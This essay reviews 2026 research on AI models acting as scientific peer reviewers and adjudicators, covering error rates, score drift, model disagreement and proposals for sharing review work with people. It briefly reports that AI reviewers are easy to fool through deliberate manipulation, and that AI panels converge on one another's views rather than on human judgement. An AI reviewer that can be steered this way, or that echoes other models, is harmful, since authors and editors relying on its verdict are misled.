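Many tests of AI reviewers measure how often they agree with human scores or the final decision. This is a poor test, partly because the decisions are unreliable, as the NeurIPS experiments with two committees showed. It also ignores the reasons for the verdict. Suppose a conference rejects the Slowstep paper because of a gap in its second lemma. One AI reviewer also recommends rejection, but because it wrongly says the paper has no translation experiment. Another finds the gap but recommends acceptance because it thinks the authors can repair it. The second review is more useful, even though it disagrees with the conference's decision.

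Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They split human and AI reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms, and 45 scientists with knowledge of the relevant subfields spent 469 hours scoring them. The scientists answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. Is it correct and clearly stated?
2. If so, does it concern something significant?
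3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

This order prevents a reviewer from earning credit for strong evidence about a trivial point. It also splits the assessment of a review into parts, much as decomposition does for a paper.

One AI reviewer, for example, objected that a program for simulating molecules could fail because it solved an important equation without guarding against a known numerical problem. As evidence, the reviewer quoted the paper's description of the method, the line of code that solved the equation, and a warning in the software's documentation. A non-expert could check that all three quotations appear in their sources, but would need help to tell whether the problem was likely to affect the paper's results.

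OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combined all three questions, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were about as good as the top-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues no human reviewer had mentioned.

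In the comparison that produced the 60.0%, the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, so they could leave out their weaker points, while human reviewers made 8.8 on average. The figure therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 usually wrote the better review. On the study's website, CMU (Carnegie Mellon University) reports that GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers when the comparison used full reviews.

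Most of the incorrect AI criticisms arose because the models lacked knowledge of a subfield's usual methods, lost track of information in long papers and supplementary files, or treated minor issues as serious. A non-expert judge would have particular trouble noticing the first of these weaknesses. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) describes a related problem of emphasis, in which a criticism may be correct but concern a detail that hardly affects the paper's conclusions. It urges human reviewers to weigh criticisms of appendices appropriately.

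Kim and colleagues' result on incorrect claims also differs from that of King and Worthington, who found that AI reviews contained fewer of them than human reviews. King and Worthington used a newer Claude model and mostly social science papers, and counted a claim as incorrect only if the draft contradicted it. Kim and colleagues had specialists judge each criticism, who could also catch errors that came from misunderstanding the field.

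### Repeating the same review

A reviewer whose verdict changes from one attempt to the next is hard to rely on, even if each review contains good criticisms. In October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested the consistency of AI models by having each one review 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions. They collected nearly 14,000 reviews, according to *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026). The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

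This sounds worse than it is, because ten identical scores in a row is a strict requirement. Suppose a model gives each paper its usual score with probability p, independently each time. Then

p^10 = 0.565, so p ≈ 0.94

This simple calculation treats all papers alike, but it suggests that the model gave its usual score about 94% of the time. All ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

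A one-point difference can still decide whether a borderline paper is accepted. A conference could reduce this variation cheaply by running the model several times and averaging the scores. Averaging would not correct an error that the model makes every time, and consistent scores can still be useless, as they would be if the model gave every paper a 6.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared versions of AI models and argues against treating their scores as stable measurements of quality. A conference that accepts papers above a pass mark would have to keep using the same version and recheck the pass mark after any update.

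Reviews by models from different developers can differ much more. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles already published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and other leading journals. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, while another did so for all of them. Across the four models, 75.6% of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection.

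The models' harsh verdicts weren't necessarily wrong, since a published article can be unsound and a reviewer can reasonably want major changes to a good paper. But the verdicts didn't show that the models were good at finding serious problems. Hamroun also planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, and the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws.

### Nine AI adjudicators and a rejected paper

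At a conference, a senior researcher called an area chair usually reads the reviews and recommends a decision. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tested AI models as both reviewers and area chairs. They used 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences and up to eight AI reviewers from different model families.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes one of the papers, which a conference had rejected. Nine AI adjudicators read AI reviews of the paper, and all nine recommended accepting it. When they read the original human reviews instead, a majority agreed with the rejection. Overall, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when using AI reviews and 5.8% when using human reviews.

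This comparison favours the human reviews because the conferences read them before making their decisions, so an adjudicator who reads them has much of the information that led to the decision. The rise from 5.8% to 11.2% therefore doesn't show that AI reviews led to twice as many wrong decisions. The conference may also have been wrong to reject the paper that all nine adjudicators accepted.

Eight AI reviewers together predicted human ratings only about as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and they missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, which fits Kohli's finding that nine models were equivalent to about two independent votes.

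When the models read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. A judge might mistake this agreement for a sign that they had found the right answer. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the reviewers had missed, and discouraging them from conforming. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

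AI adjudicators are sometimes stricter than human ones. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) gave GPT-4o the human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Among papers whose final assessment was written by people without signs of AI help, the people had accepted 40.7% and GPT-4o accepted 17.6%. GPT-4o accepted none of the papers that the conference had rejected, and it rejected more than half of those that the conference had accepted. A non-expert can't correct for an AI adjudicator's bias just by making every verdict stricter, because the bias depends on the model and on the reviews it reads.

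### Who should make the decision

King and Worthington would let AI do most of the reviewing. In a proposal that Turner describes, a journal would publish an official prompt, and authors would use it to get an AI review and improve their paper. They would then submit the paper with the final AI review and a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. The editor would also see a second AI review from a secret prompt, ask human reviewers about difficult cases, and make the decision.

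Letting authors run the official prompt on their own papers could remove many mistakes before anyone else reads them. It also lets authors revise repeatedly until the prompt produces no criticisms, which creates the same incentive as training an AI system against a fixed rubric. Some AAAI participants similarly worried that authors would write papers to suit AI preferences. The secret prompt would catch some of these papers, but fewer if both prompts used the same model, which could miss the same flaws each time.

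AI reviewers are also open to deliberate manipulation, as Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, reports.

Turner accepts that AI reviews can do much of the work of helping authors improve a paper, and thinks his earlier proposal for dividing the work between AI and people may have been too cautious. But he argues that an accountable person has to decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal, because that is a judgement about what a field should read. An editor can explain the decision and bear the consequences if the journal publishes a harmful mistake, so his argument doesn't depend on people being more accurate than AI.

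In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) proposes that authors submit a short brief for people and a detailed record of the experiments for machines. AI systems would check the record, partly by rerunning the analysis, while human reviewers would judge only whether the work is worthwhile. A paper would have to pass both tests, so one with unsound experiments would be rejected even if its brief was exciting.

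Kostakos accepts that "worthwhile" is more subjective than the usual criteria and that an AI model could choose a field's goals as rationally as people can. He replies that reviewers already present their tastes as judgements about soundness, and that asking about worth openly would let others challenge their answers. The checking half of the proposal is weaker, because machines can rerun an analysis only if the authors provide everything it needs. In the FactReview test, agents got usable evidence from the code of only eight of the 300 papers.

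Li, a computational biologist, disagrees with handing over even this much to AI. He considers expert review without AI influence essential, and argues that no study has tested how AI reviews affect an ordinary review cycle, in which authors must answer every comment. AAAI's authors did not have to answer the AI reviews point by point. Li describes an AI review with more than 30 points on a paper he was also reviewing, and worries about the effect on authors who must reply to each one. Even if every point is correct, answering them all takes time away from the few that matter.

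Li also recognises that journals can't enforce a ban, because a reviewer can always claim to have used AI only to polish the wording. He would instead let editors discard reviews that they strongly suspect are fully AI-generated. He is more open to AI feedback on the reviews that people submit, and cites a study by Thakkar and colleagues in which such feedback helped reviewers. The AI would help a person write a better review without adding its own criticisms of the paper.
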